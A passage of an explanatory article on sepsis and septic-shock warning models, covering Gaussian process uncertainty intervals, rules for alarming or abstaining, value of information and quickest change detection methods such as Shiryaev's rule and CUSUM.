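The method assumes that, among patients with the same recorded features, those whom doctors treated were at no higher risk than those they did not treat. This is doubtful, because a doctor may give fluids after noticing cold, mottled skin, which none of the ten signals captures. The treated patients would then have been at higher risk than untreated patients with the same data, and the model would underestimate the risk for others like them. Even so, the method is much better than recording all treated patients as safe.

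### Making the calculation affordable

An exact Gaussian process requires inverting a matrix with one row per measurement, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Some patients in the Boston data had 2,500 readings per signal. Ten such signals make 25,000 readings, the cube of which is about 16 trillion. Soleimani and colleagues report that earlier joint models had handled one to three signals with 10 to 50 measurements each.

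Their solution is to summarize each curve by its values at a small number of chosen times, called inducing points, and to estimate the rest of the curve from those. With *M* inducing points, *N* readings per signal, *D* signals and *R* shared curves, the work is proportional to

$$(R + D)(M^3 + N M^2)$$

With inducing points, the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of readings and the number of signals. Using 20 inducing points, the same patient needs about 12 million units of computation instead of 16 trillion. Fitting one patient's curves took about three seconds on an ordinary four-core computer, which is fast enough for a system that updates a few times an hour.

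The inducing-point approximation loses some detail. The points lie on a regular grid, so 20 of them spread across a five-day stay are about six hours apart. A curve with a length-scale of 100 minutes can change a great deal in that time, so the approximation will blur a sudden drop in pressure even if a monitor recorded it every few minutes. Adding more points would reduce the blurring, but the computation grows with the square of their number or faster.

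### Staff measure more when they are worried

The joint model assumes that data are missing at random, which means that, given everything in the record, the chance that a reading is missing doesn't depend on anything outside the record. If that holds, a model can learn from the values alone, without accounting for why staff took each measurement.

Some measurements on a ward fit the assumption. A nurse who follows the NEWS2 chart checks a patient hourly because of a score already in the record, and a doctor who repeats a blood test because the last result was high is also responding to recorded data. Extra, unscheduled checks can violate the assumption. If a nurse takes the man's blood pressure at two in the morning because he looks grey, his appearance is evidence that none of the ten signals captures.

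The joint model can then underestimate risk or overstate uncertainty. When worried staff suddenly start measuring a patient more often and the readings stay normal, the model uses the normal values but not the increase in frequency, so its estimate is probably too low. If experienced staff have left a patient unmeasured because he is sitting up and eating breakfast, his interval widens as though nobody knew how he was.

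Sicker patients have fuller records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anesthetics. Those with severe, life-threatening disease had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 272 common laboratory tests in two large Boston hospitals. For most of the tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with the patient's chance of survival, regardless of the result.

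This also affects how far to trust the joint model's results. Soleimani and colleagues kept only patients with at least two measurements of every signal, so that the simpler methods they compared it with would work. By Rusanov and colleagues' reasoning, this skews the sample toward sicker patients. It also excludes the patients with the fewest measurements, for whom an uncertainty interval should be most useful.

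The natural response is to give the model the timing of each measurement as well as its value. GRU-D, an earlier neural network reviewed in *SepsisLens* (2026), takes as inputs whether each value is missing and how long ago it was last measured. *Measurement-Triggered Channel Memories for Irregularly Sampled Clinical and Wearable Time Series* (Keski-Valkama, 2026) goes further with a small network that updates its memory for each signal only when a new measurement of that signal arrives. On P19, a public sepsis benchmark, this network reached an AUC of 0.916, equal to the best published result under the same protocol. Boosted trees, a much older technique that combines many simple decision rules, scored 0.914. This difference is too small to give a hospital a strong reason to choose a neural network for ranking patients, and neither score is evidence about uncertainty intervals.

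Using the timing of measurements has two drawbacks. A model that relies on staff suspicion will tend to flag patients whom staff already suspect, and those alarms are the least useful. The CONCERN system nevertheless deliberately uses nurses' charting habits, and did so in a large trial. The model also learns the habits of one hospital. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to bring TREWScore to intensive care in Utrecht, where staff recorded vital signs more often than in the Boston data. A model that had learned to treat frequent measurement as a sign of danger could raise the estimated risk of nearly every patient there.

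Utrecht also had only 31 of the 54 candidate features readily available, and the team could not reconstruct one feature because the original paper didn't define it clearly. They decided not to test the score on their own patients.

Using the timing of measurements gives a model more information but makes it depend on local routine. This is probably the better choice for a hospital that trains and regularly retrains a model on its own records, but the case for it is much weaker for software sold to hundreds of hospitals.

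### Other ways to get an interval

The joint model's hazard is a weighted sum, so clinicians can inspect it, but it cannot represent interactions, such as a fast pulse that matters only when blood pressure is falling. *Learning to Detect Sepsis with a Multitask Gaussian Process RNN Classifier* (2017) keeps the Gaussian process but replaces the hazard with a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step. The Gaussian process supplies plausible curves at regular times, the network turns them into a prediction, and both parts are trained together. On records from Duke University's hospitals, this raised the AUC by 4.3% compared with the same kind of network without a Gaussian process.

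*An Improved Multi-Output Gaussian Process RNN with Real-Time Validation* (Futoma, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) refined the design for use by a sepsis response team. *Early Recognition of Sepsis with Gaussian Process Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2019) replaces the recurrent network with one that scans the whole series for patterns. In any of these designs, software could draw a hundred plausible sets of curves for a patient, run the network on each, and use the spread of the hundred resulting probabilities as an uncertainty interval. But averaging them into a single probability discards that interval.

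An ensemble instead gets its spread from differences among the predictions of perhaps ten copies of a network, each trained from a different random starting point or on a different sample of patients. The predictions tend to differ for unusual patients, for whom the training data were little help. A Bayesian neural network has a similar purpose, but uses a probability distribution for each of its weights instead of separate copies. Both approaches cover the uncertainty about parameters that the joint model leaves out, but they don't automatically cover the uncertainty caused by gaps in the record. If all ten copies receive the same carried-forward pressure of 118, their predictions may be similar but wrong. A thorough system would run several networks on several plausible sets of curves, which would take many times as much computation.

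A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with the probability of each one given those that influence it. Valik and colleagues built a sepsis model of this type. If nobody has measured lactate, the network calculates the risk for each possible lactate level and averages the results, weighted by how likely each level is given the patient's other data. This avoids the bias of filling in a single guess. The network's usual output is still one probability, which doesn't show whether the patient had a full set of tests or almost none.

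Much recent work tries to estimate uncertainty with less computation or to forecast further ahead. *Lévy Attention* (2026) calculates uncertainty from the part of a neural network that weights past observations, so one run gives both a prediction and a margin of error. *Generative Modeling of Clinical Time Series via Latent Stochastic Differential Equations* (2025) describes a patient as a hidden state that drifts over time under constant random disturbance. Of the methods it compares, this approach gave the most accurate forecasts and best-calibrated margins of error for heart rate and temperature in intensive care.

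Soleimani and colleagues based the hazard only on the patient's past, because they considered forecasting the signals themselves too difficult over 12 to 48 hours. *PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN* (2026) instead forecasts many possible futures for all the signals together and counts how often they cross a dangerous threshold. A clinician can judge whether those futures are plausible, which is harder to do with a hazard.

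Researchers can test a margin of error for blood pressure by hiding a reading and checking whether it falls inside the margin. They can't test an interval around an event probability this way, because they observe only whether the patient goes into shock, not a probability such as 21%. Soleimani and colleagues judged their intervals indirectly, by whether the alarms improved. Direct tests on vital signs give some reason for caution. *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting* (2025) compares several uncertainty estimates on two intensive-care datasets by checking whether forecasts with wider margins were less accurate. That relationship generally weakened between one and three steps ahead, and a warning system has to look hours ahead to be useful.

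## The rule for alarming, standing down or waiting

An uncertainty interval shows how far a patient's real risk might be from the best estimate, but staff still need to know whether to go to the bedside. Soleimani and colleagues derived a rule that uses the interval to choose one of three actions. The system can raise an alarm, give an all-clear (a prediction that the patient will not go into shock within, say, 12 hours), or abstain and decide again when more data arrive.

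### Three costs and a bad case

A false alarm has a cost, and so does a missed event. Abstaining has a cost too, because it puts off a decision that might have helped. Only the relative sizes matter, so the rule measures everything against the cost of a missed event:

$$L_1 = \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a missed event}}, \qquad L_2 = \frac{\text{cost of abstaining}}{\text{cost of a missed event}}$$

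*L*₁ is the reciprocal of the earlier cost ratio *R*. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, *R* is 10 and *L*₁ is 0.1.

If the event probability *H* were known exactly, the expected loss would be *H* for an all-clear, *L*₁(1 − *H*) for an alarm and *L*₂ for abstaining. But the joint model gives only a distribution for *H*, so the expected losses for an all-clear and an alarm are uncertain too.

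Soleimani and colleagues deal with this by comparing the actions in a bad case. For each action they take a high quantile of the expected cost, such as the 95th percentile, which the cost has only a 5% chance of exceeding. An all-clear turns out badly if the risk is higher than it seemed, so its bad-case cost depends on the upper end of the interval, *u*. An alarm turns out badly if the risk is lower than it seemed, so its bad-case cost depends on the lower end, *l*. The three numbers to compare are

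$$\text{all-clear: } u \qquad\quad \text{alarm: } L_1(1-l) \qquad\quad \text{abstain: } L_2$$

and the system takes the action with the smallest. With the 95th percentile, *l* and *u* are the ends of a 90% interval. The bad case covers only ignorance about *H*, not chance in how the illness develops.

An alarm is at least as good as waiting when *L*₁(1 − *l*) is no more than *L*₂, which rearranges to *l* ≥ 1 − *L*₂/*L*₁. An all-clear is at least as good as waiting when *u* ≤ *L*₂. For a sufficiently wide interval, the rule is therefore:

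- Raise an alarm if the lower end is at least 1 − *L*₂/*L*₁.
- Give an all-clear if the upper end is at most *L*₂.
- Otherwise wait.

The interval is wide enough if

$$u - l \;\ge\; L_2 + \frac{L_2}{L_1} - 1$$

A narrower interval cannot have both its upper end above *L*₂ and its lower end below 1 − *L*₂/*L*₁. Waiting therefore never has the lowest loss, and the system compares only the other two actions. It raises an alarm if *u* + *L*₁*l* is at least *L*₁, and otherwise gives an all-clear.

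A wide interval need not delay a decision if every value in it leads to the same action. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of statins, which doctors sometimes prescribe when a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke exceeds 10%. An interval from 30% to 95% may be good enough because it lies entirely above 10%, whereas an interval from 5% to 30%, though much narrower, may not be, because it spans 10%.

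### Chow's rule for a single probability

Most systems produce a single event probability, *p*, instead of an interval, so both ends of the interval in the policy equal *p*. The system then gives an all-clear if *p* is at most *L*₂, raises an alarm if *p* is at least 1 − *L*₂/*L*₁, and abstains in between. This is very similar to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1957 for machines that recognize characters.

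This middle band exists only if *L*₂ is less than *L*₁/(1 + *L*₁). If the loss from abstaining is greater than that, the system never abstains, and it raises an alarm when *p* reaches *L*₁/(1 + *L*₁), which equals the break-even probability 1/(1 + *R*).

Chow's rule, which applies well beyond hospitals, is that a system should decline to predict whenever the expected loss from its prediction reaches the penalty for declining (*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, 2025). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case where both kinds of error are equally bad and abstaining is penalized a fifth as much as an error. The system then predicts "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, predicts "no" if it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. A probability of 0.88 therefore leads to the same decision as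 0.96.

Chow's rule uses the same band for every patient, so a hospital that widens the band to hold back uncertain alarms also abstains on patients whose risk it knows well. The quantile rule, by contrast, widens the band only for patients with wide intervals. Chow's rule also performs badly when the probabilities contain large errors, according to work by Fumera and colleagues cited in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010).

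### Five worked decisions

The table applies both rules to the two patients from the earlier calculation, one with frequent measurements (0.14 to 0.33) and one with few (0.05 to 0.71). The last row is for a new, low-risk patient. The three cost columns show bad-case costs as fractions of the cost of a missed event. Chow's rule uses the mean of *H*.

| *L*₁ and *L*₂ | Interval (mean) | All-clear | Alarm | Wait | Quantile rule | Chow's rule |
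|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.35 | 0.14–0.33 (0.22) | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.35 | All-clear | All-clear |
| 0.5 and 0.35 | 0.05–0.71 (0.27) | 0.71 | 0.475 | 0.35 | Wait | All-clear |
| 0.1 and 0.09 | 0.14–0.33 (0.22) | 0.33 | 0.086 | 0.09 | Alarm | Alarm |
| 0.1 and 0.09 | 0.05–0.71 (0.27) | 0.71 | 0.095 | 0.09 | Wait | Alarm |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0–0.15 (0.05) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Alarm | All-clear |

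In the top two rows, a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm, so the break-even probability is one third. Chow's rule clears both patients because both mean risks are below that. The quantile rule also clears the patient with frequent measurements, because the upper end of his interval is below 0.35. It doesn't clear the other patient, whose risk could be as high as 0.71.

A ratio of two is probably far too low for septic shock. With a ratio of ten, as in the next two rows, both patients are well above the break-even probability of 9%, and Chow's rule raises an alarm for both. The quantile rule holds back the alarm for the patient with few measurements, because his risk is uncertain and could be as low as 5%.

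Uncertainty has the opposite effect in the last row. The loss from waiting is twice the loss from a false alarm, so the system never waits, however wide the interval. This patient's mean risk of 5% is below break-even, so Chow's rule gives no alarm. But his risk could be 15%, which makes the bad case of an all-clear worse than the bad case of an alarm, so the quantile rule gives one. When the loss from waiting rules it out and a miss is worse than a false alarm, a wider interval generally makes an alarm more likely. This is because the test *u* + *L*₁*l* ≥ *L*₁ multiplies the lower end of the interval, *l*, by *L*₁. If *L*₁ is 0.1, a fall in *l* has only a tenth of the effect of an equal rise in the upper end, *u*.

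The man recovering from bowel surgery has an estimated risk of 6%, with an interval from 2% to 35%. With a ratio of ten, the bad-case loss is 0.35 for an all-clear and 0.098 for an alarm. The system therefore waits if the loss from waiting is 0.07. It calls the doctor if that loss is 0.2, perhaps because the ward is so busy that nobody will look at him again for hours. Chow's rule gives an all-clear in both cases.

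### The 2017 experiment

Soleimani and colleagues tested the joint model and the quantile rule together on intensive-care records from MIMIC-II, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital. They used 3,151 patients and set aside 788 for testing, including 101 who went into septic shock. The system made five predictions for each test patient, evenly spaced over two days. This period ended 15 minutes before the shock, or at the end of the usable record for patients who had none.

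All five competing methods produced a single probability and used Chow's rule. The most informative comparison was with a Gaussian process of the same kind as the joint model's. The researchers fitted it to the measurements alone, then passed only its average curves to the hazard, so the later calculation had no information about gaps in the record. Another method used smooth regression curves in the same way. The other three were logistic regression, a support vector machine (a classifier that can draw curved boundaries between groups) and a recurrent neural network, all using four-hour averages.

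| Method | AUC | Sensitivity at a 20% false-positive rate | Best sensitivity with PPV above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model with quantile rule | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Gaussian process, average curves only | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Regression curves | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.12 |

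Abstaining on a patient who is about to go into shock counts as a missed case here, so no method could raise its sensitivity by declining the hard cases. With at least half of all alarms true, the range where a hospital would want to operate, the joint model detected 68% of positive cases, against 51% for the Gaussian process used without its uncertainty.

The PPV is high partly because about 13% of the patients had shock. If a hospital used the joint model on a ward where 20 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate, and it kept its 75% sensitivity and 20% false-positive rate, it would produce 15 true alarms and 196 false ones, a PPV of 7%. A competing model with 62% sensitivity and the same false-positive rate would have a PPV of 6%. The joint model would catch two or three more patients per 1,000, but staff would hardly notice a difference in the share of false alarms.

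The neural network in the comparison dates from 2017 and received four-hour averages with the gaps filled in, whereas later networks also use the timing of each measurement. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the joint model beat the usual methods of 2017, but much weaker evidence about how it would perform against current methods.

### Who was left out

The experiment excluded the patients with the fewest measurements, for whom the interval should matter most. TREWScore's cohort from the same database had 2,291 patients with septic shock, and about one in six (388) remained in this experiment.

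The best reply is that Soleimani and colleagues imposed the restriction to help the competing models, so it probably made the joint model's advantage look smaller than it would among all patients.

That is plausible, but this experiment can't show whether it is true. When a patient has only one or two readings, the interval depends mostly on the model's assumptions about how signals vary in general, and those could be wrong for such patients. The rule might also return "wait" for nearly all of them, which would avoid false alarms without helping anyone.

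### Costs chosen after the fact

To use the rule, a hospital must choose *L*₁, *L*₂ and the quantile before it knows what will happen to its patients. The researchers instead tried many combinations and reported the best sensitivity each method achieved at a given PPV. Some of that performance is luck, because the combination that works best on one set of 788 patients will usually do a little worse on the next 788. The joint model had three settings while its competitors had two, so it had more chances to score well by luck.

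*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* argues more generally against deriving thresholds from patient data, because a threshold should reflect the harm of false positives and the benefit of true positives, which can't be worked out from predictions and outcomes.

The best defense is that the experiment compared methods rather than choosing settings for a hospital. Hospitals weigh errors and delays differently, so trying many combinations of settings shows what each method could offer all of them. Every competing method could also be tuned through its own two settings, and an advantage of 17 percentage points is probably too large to come from one extra setting.

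The paper gives standard errors of about 0.01 for these sensitivities, based on only ten random resamplings of the test data. The team's patent application, *Medical Adverse Event Prediction, Reporting, and Prevention* (2018), reports a sensitivity of 0.66 for the joint model at the same PPV, with a standard deviation of 0.05. It describes what seems to be an earlier version of the experiment, with predictions over three days ending an hour before shock. With 101 shock patients, 0.05 is the more realistic margin of error, so the joint model's advantage is less certain than it would be with a margin of 0.01.

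The joint model's sensitivity was almost the same in the patent as in the paper, but its competitors' results were very different. The Gaussian process that discarded its uncertainty reached 0.18 in the patent and 0.51 in the paper, while logistic regression reached 0.41 in the patent and 0.18 in the paper. The joint model came first in both, so its ranking is much more reliable than the size of its lead over any particular competitor.

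A hospital that fixed the costs in advance would still have to choose the quantile. It can estimate, at least roughly, the harm from a missed event or a false alarm, but it has no comparable evidence about whether to plan for the 95th percentile or the 70th. The choice can change the decision. With the costs in the table's first two rows, the decision for the patient with few measurements is to wait if the hospital uses the 95th percentile. If it uses the 70th, the upper end of his interval falls to 0.33 and he gets an all-clear.

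It is also hard to tell what produced the improvement, because the joint model differed from the plain Gaussian process both in learning from measurements and shock times together and in using the interval to make decisions. The researchers never ran the joint model with Chow's rule, which would have separated the two effects. This may not matter to a hospital that buys the complete system, but the result can't establish that the quantile rule itself reduces false alarms.

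### Whether the interval matters at all

There is also a theoretical case against the quantile rule. At any single moment, a hospital that wants the lowest average cost needs only the mean of *H*. The expected cost of an all-clear is *H* and that of an alarm is *L*₁(1 − *H*). Both are straight-line functions of *H*, so their averages over every plausible value are

$$\mathbb{E}[H] \qquad \text{and} \qquad L_1\left(1 - \mathbb{E}[H]\right)$$

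Neither depends on the width of the interval. On average, patients whose risk is certainly 5% will have as many shocks and false alarms as patients whose risk is equally likely to be 0% or 10%.

Using a rule not based on the mean therefore raises the average harm. Among 1,000 patients like the one in the table's last row, with a mean risk of 5% and a ratio of ten, a system that stays silent misses 50 events. If it follows the quantile rule instead, it raises an alarm for all of them and produces 950 false alarms. These do as much harm as 95 missed events, nearly twice the harm of staying silent.

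Part of the problem is that it uses a different bad case for each action. It uses a risk of 15% to evaluate the all-clear and a risk of zero to evaluate the alarm, but this patient's risk can't be both.

One reply is that the system needs the distribution to calculate the mean correctly. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who would choose a prostate biopsy at a cancer risk of 5% or more. The model's equation gives 5.1%, which favors the biopsy, but averaging over the uncertainty in the equation gives 4.7%, which doesn't. For the patient with few measurements, the best guess of the hazard gave a risk of 0.21, while the mean was 0.27. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even probability is 0.25, so the mean justifies an alarm and the best guess doesn't. This is a good reason to calculate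 the whole distribution, but once the system has the mean, it could discard the rest.

Another reply is that people dislike unknown probabilities and may be entitled to. *Ambiguity preferences for health* describes Daniel Ellsberg's classic example, in which people can win a prize by drawing a ball of a given color from one of two urns. Whichever color wins, they tend to prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to one with an unknown mixture. No single probability for the unknown urn can explain that preference, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Planning for the bad end of an interval has a similar effect.

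Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, worked out that when the probability of disease is ambiguous, aversion to ambiguity makes testing more attractive if the doctor would otherwise not treat, and less attractive if the doctor would otherwise treat. This supports holding back a doubtful all-clear until there is more information, but gives less support to holding back an alarm, as the quantile rule does in the table's fourth row.

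Aversion to ambiguity makes more sense for one patient making one choice than for a hospital. Among thousands of patients with gaps in their records, some will be at higher risk than the mean and others at lower risk, so the errors will largely cancel out. Model errors will not cancel, because they affect many patients in the same direction, and a hospital has good reason to guard against them. But the joint model's interval mostly leaves out model errors and instead covers the uncertainty from gaps in the records, for which this caution is least justified.

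### The value of another reading

The strongest argument for using the interval is that the system can act again later. Riley and colleagues quote Vickers and colleagues' remark that "decision analysis tells us which decision to make for now." The spread of plausible risks shows whether it is worth finding out more before deciding. *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* measures uncertainty by the benefit a hospital loses because it cannot identify the best decision.

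The calculation compares the expected cost of deciding now with the expected cost of deciding after learning *H*:

$$V = \min\left\{\mathbb{E}[H],\; L_1(1-\mathbb{E}[H])\right\} - \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left\{H,\; L_1(1-H)\right\}\right]$$

Of the two patients with *L*₁ = 0.5, the one with few measurements has an expected loss of 0.27 if staff give an all-clear now. If they could learn his true *H* first, they would raise an alarm whenever it exceeded one third, and the expected loss would fall to about 0.18. Learning *H* is therefore worth 0.09, or 9% of the loss from a missed event. For the patient with frequent measurements, it is worth about 0.002, because his risk is very unlikely to be above one third. Another blood pressure reading won't reveal *H* exactly, so these figures are upper limits on what the reading is worth.

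Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, based a rule for abstaining on the same quantity, which they call expected regret. Their system abstains when expected regret exceeds a set threshold, however likely its prediction is to be wrong. They designed it for models with too little training data rather than patients with too few readings. They tested it only on simulated data, where it had the lowest regret at every training set size.

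The two approaches can lead to different decisions. Suppose the loss from abstaining is 0.2 and *L*₁ is still 0.5. Chow's rule then abstains when the mean risk is between 0.2 and 0.6, so it delays a decision on the patient with frequent measurements, whose mean is 0.22. But most of the uncertainty about him is about how his illness will develop, so another reading now would be almost no use. A regret rule would give him the all-clear and save the nurse's time for the other patient.

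Neither rule is best for every purpose. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) prove that a system that has to limit both its average error and its average regret on the cases it accepts should rank cases by a weighted sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Equal weights give Chow's rule, and putting all the weight on epistemic uncertainty gives the regret rule. If abstaining hands the case to a senior doctor with better judgment, equal weights are reasonable, because the doctor can help wherever the system is likely to be wrong. If abstaining only prompts another reading, most of the weight should go on the uncertainty that a reading can reduce.

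The quantile rule is a rough substitute for this calculation. It tends to wait when the interval is wide and crosses the point where the decision changes, which is usually when another reading is worth most. This justifies the rule better than risk aversion does, but it also suggests that calculating the value of a reading directly would work better.

### A fixed price for waiting

The quantile rule accounts for delay only through *L*₂, which is the same for every patient and every wait. But if another reading is worth 0.09 for one patient and 0.002 for another, the net loss from waiting should differ between them. The rule also doesn't account for how long a patient has already waited. At *L*₂ = 0.35, three abstentions in a row add up to a loss of 1.05, more than the loss for a missed event, yet the rule treats the third abstention like the first.

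A fixed penalty for waiting is easy to set and explain, and the system decides again whenever it has new data. If staff keep measuring the patient, the patient's uncertainty interval will usually narrow enough for the system to alarm or stand down, so the penalty doesn't need to grow over time. A hospital could also limit how many times in a row the system can wait.

This defense works in intensive care, where the next reading is minutes away. On a ward, the man recovering from surgery may have no further measurements until eight in the morning. His interval will stay wide or widen, so the rule will keep returning "wait", with the same penalty each time, while any infection has four more hours to develop.

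## Pricing each hour of delay: alarms as a sequential decision

A system that checks a patient every hour can apply its rule independently each time, with the same fixed penalty for abstaining, or it can plan ahead. Planning ahead requires weighing the value of the next measurement against the harm of waiting for it.

Suppose there is a 12% chance that a patient has started to deteriorate, and a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.88 for raising an alarm now and 1.2 for giving the all-clear, so a rule based only on the present risk would raise the alarm. But suppose the next reading will be abnormal for 75% of patients who are deteriorating and 25% of those who are not. If staff wait for it and call a doctor only if it is abnormal, the expected loss is 0.52, of which 0.22 comes from false alarms and 0.30 from missed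 cases. Using the reading therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.36 compared with raising the alarm now.

Waiting for another reading can also do harm. If a missed case counts as 10 units of harm because it delays treatment by three hours, each hour of delay counts as 3.3. With a 12% chance that the patient is deteriorating, the expected harm of waiting an hour is 0.40, slightly more than the reading is worth, so the system should raise the alarm now. If a nurse can repeat the reading in fifteen minutes, the expected harm is only 0.10 and the wait is worthwhile. A fixed penalty for abstaining would lead to the same decision in both cases.

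### Shiryaev's rule

Planning further ahead is harder because the system can wait again after each reading. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection, and work on it began in factories. In the 1920s and 1930s, Walter Shewhart proposed control charts that raise an alarm when the latest measurement falls outside set limits. NEWS2 works similarly because it scores only the newest set of readings. Halme and Koivunen (2026) point out in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that ignoring earlier measurements can make small changes very slow to detect. For example, a patient whose readings are all slightly off for six hours may never reach a NEWS2 trigger.

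In the 1960s the mathematician Albert Shiryaev found the best rule for a simple version of the problem. Readings follow one distribution until an unknown time ν, when the change happens, and another distribution afterwards. The alarm time *T* should minimize

$$P(T < \nu) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[(T-\nu)^+\right]$$

The first term is the probability of a false alarm, meaning one raised before the change. The second is λ times the expected delay in hours, where an early alarm counts as zero delay and λ is the weight given to an hour's delay relative to a false alarm.

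Let *p* be the posterior probability, meaning the probability that the change has already happened, given every reading so far. (This differs from the event probability *H*, which concerns the coming hours.) Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, derive the best rule from an equation for *J*(*p*), the lowest expected cost from now on. With a false alarm costing 1, it is

$$J(p) = \min\left\{\,1-p,\;\; \lambda p + \mathbb{E}[J(p')]\,\right\}$$

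where *p*′ is the posterior after the next reading. An alarm now costs 1 − *p*. Waiting costs λ*p* for the hour, plus whatever the best plan costs after that. The two costs cross at a single value of *p*, so the best rule is to raise an alarm once the posterior reaches a threshold.

The threshold usually has no simple formula, but the equation gives an upper limit. The expected loss is at least λ*p* from waiting and 1 − *p* from an alarm, so an alarm is better whenever 1 − *p* is below λ*p*, and the threshold can never exceed 1/(1 + λ). A threshold of 0.9 therefore makes sense only if a false alarm is at least nine times as bad as an hour's delay. In the opening example, λ is 3.3, so the threshold should be at most 23%.

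### Six readings

Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of starting to deteriorate in each hour, and each hourly reading is three times likelier if deterioration has begun. Before the first reading the probability is 1%. The reading triples the odds, which gives about 3%. During the next hour the patient has another 1% chance of starting to deteriorate, which raises the probability to 3.9%, and the second reading triples the odds again. If ρ is the hourly chance of onset and *L* is how many times likelier the reading is after onset, each update is

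$$\tilde p = p + (1-p)\rho, \qquad p' = \frac{\tilde p L}{\tilde p L + 1 - \tilde p}$$

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

A threshold of 0.5 produces an alarm at the fourth reading and a threshold of 0.9 at the sixth. The alarm goes off only once the posterior reaches the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 50% with the lower threshold and 10% with the higher one. The higher threshold delays the alarm by two hours, but the extra readings could have lowered the posterior. If the fifth reading had been normal, and three times as likely before onset as after it, the posterior would have dropped from 0.55 to 0.30.

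Reducing false alarms means waiting longer to raise an alarm. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations, where the average reading shifts by one standard deviation, a threshold of 0.9 gave false alarms in 5.9% of runs and an average delay of 8.9 readings. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut false alarms to 0.56% of runs but lengthened the average delay to 13.9 readings. Each further tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about five readings to the delay.

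The posterior depends heavily on the assumed rate of onset. In the example hospital, where 20 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate, the hourly chance of onset is about 0.02% if a stay lasts four days. At that rate, the same six readings would raise the posterior to only 18%, and it would pass 50% at the eighth reading instead of the fourth.

### CUSUM, which needs no prior

The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced, doesn't use a rate of onset at all. It keeps a running total that never falls below zero:

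$$W_n = \max\left\{0,\; W_{n-1} + \log L_n\right\}$$

In the example, each abnormal reading adds 1.1, and a reading three times as likely before onset as after subtracts 1.1. An alarm goes off when the total exceeds a limit *h*, and the average time to a false alarm is at least *e*ʰ readings. A hospital that wants at most one false alarm per 1,000 patient-hours can set *h* to 6.9. It then takes seven abnormal readings in a row to trigger an alarm. On a ward with 30 patients, this limit allows about five false alarms a week.

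Without a prior, there is no average delay to minimize, so in 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a rule by its expected delay for the worst possible time of onset, after the worst possible run of earlier readings. For CUSUM, the worst case is a patient who has looked so well that the total is at zero when deterioration begins. Lorden proved that CUSUM nearly minimizes this worst-case delay when false alarms are very rare, and George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal for independent readings.

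Halme and Koivunen compared the methods in a simulation, with each set to average 1,000 readings before a false alarm. CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, but Shiryaev's rule was quicker when the change came later. A hospital treats thousands of patients and can estimate from its records how often they deteriorate, so average delay is probably the better criterion. CUSUM is safer for software that moves between hospitals, because its limit on false alarms holds even if nobody knows the local rate of onset. Both methods still require knowledge of how readings differ before and after onset.

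CUSUM can also allow for harm that accelerates. In Halme and Koivunen's version, each extra hour of delay is worse than the last by a factor β. It differs only in adding log β to the total at every reading, which makes alarms come sooner.

### Where hospital data break the assumptions

Shiryaev's formulation treats an alarm shortly before the change as being as bad as any other false alarm, but hospitals want an alarm shortly before septic shock. Cooper and Meyn (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs*, instead replace the probability of a false alarm with a penalty that grows with how early the alarm is. Another option is to define the change as the start of the decline that leads to shock. But Soleimani and colleagues describe patients who move gradually from healthy to sick, so the decline may have no single starting hour.

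Even for sepsis, researchers disagree about the time of onset. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) applied the Sepsis-3 criteria in three ways, placing onset at organ failure, at suspected infection, or at whichever came first. The number of intensive-care admissions with sepsis in the same database ranged from 867 to 2,178. The choice of definition shifted AUC by up to 6 percentage points, slightly more than switching between prediction models did, although much of that shift came from which patients each definition excluded.

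Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three official definitions of sepsis to 198,494 hospital visits. The median time from arrival to onset was 1.7, 4.1 or 5.8 hours, depending on the definition. An alarm three hours after arrival could therefore count as early or late. Because it is so uncertain when sepsis begins, a precise penalty for each hour of delay is less meaningful than it looks.

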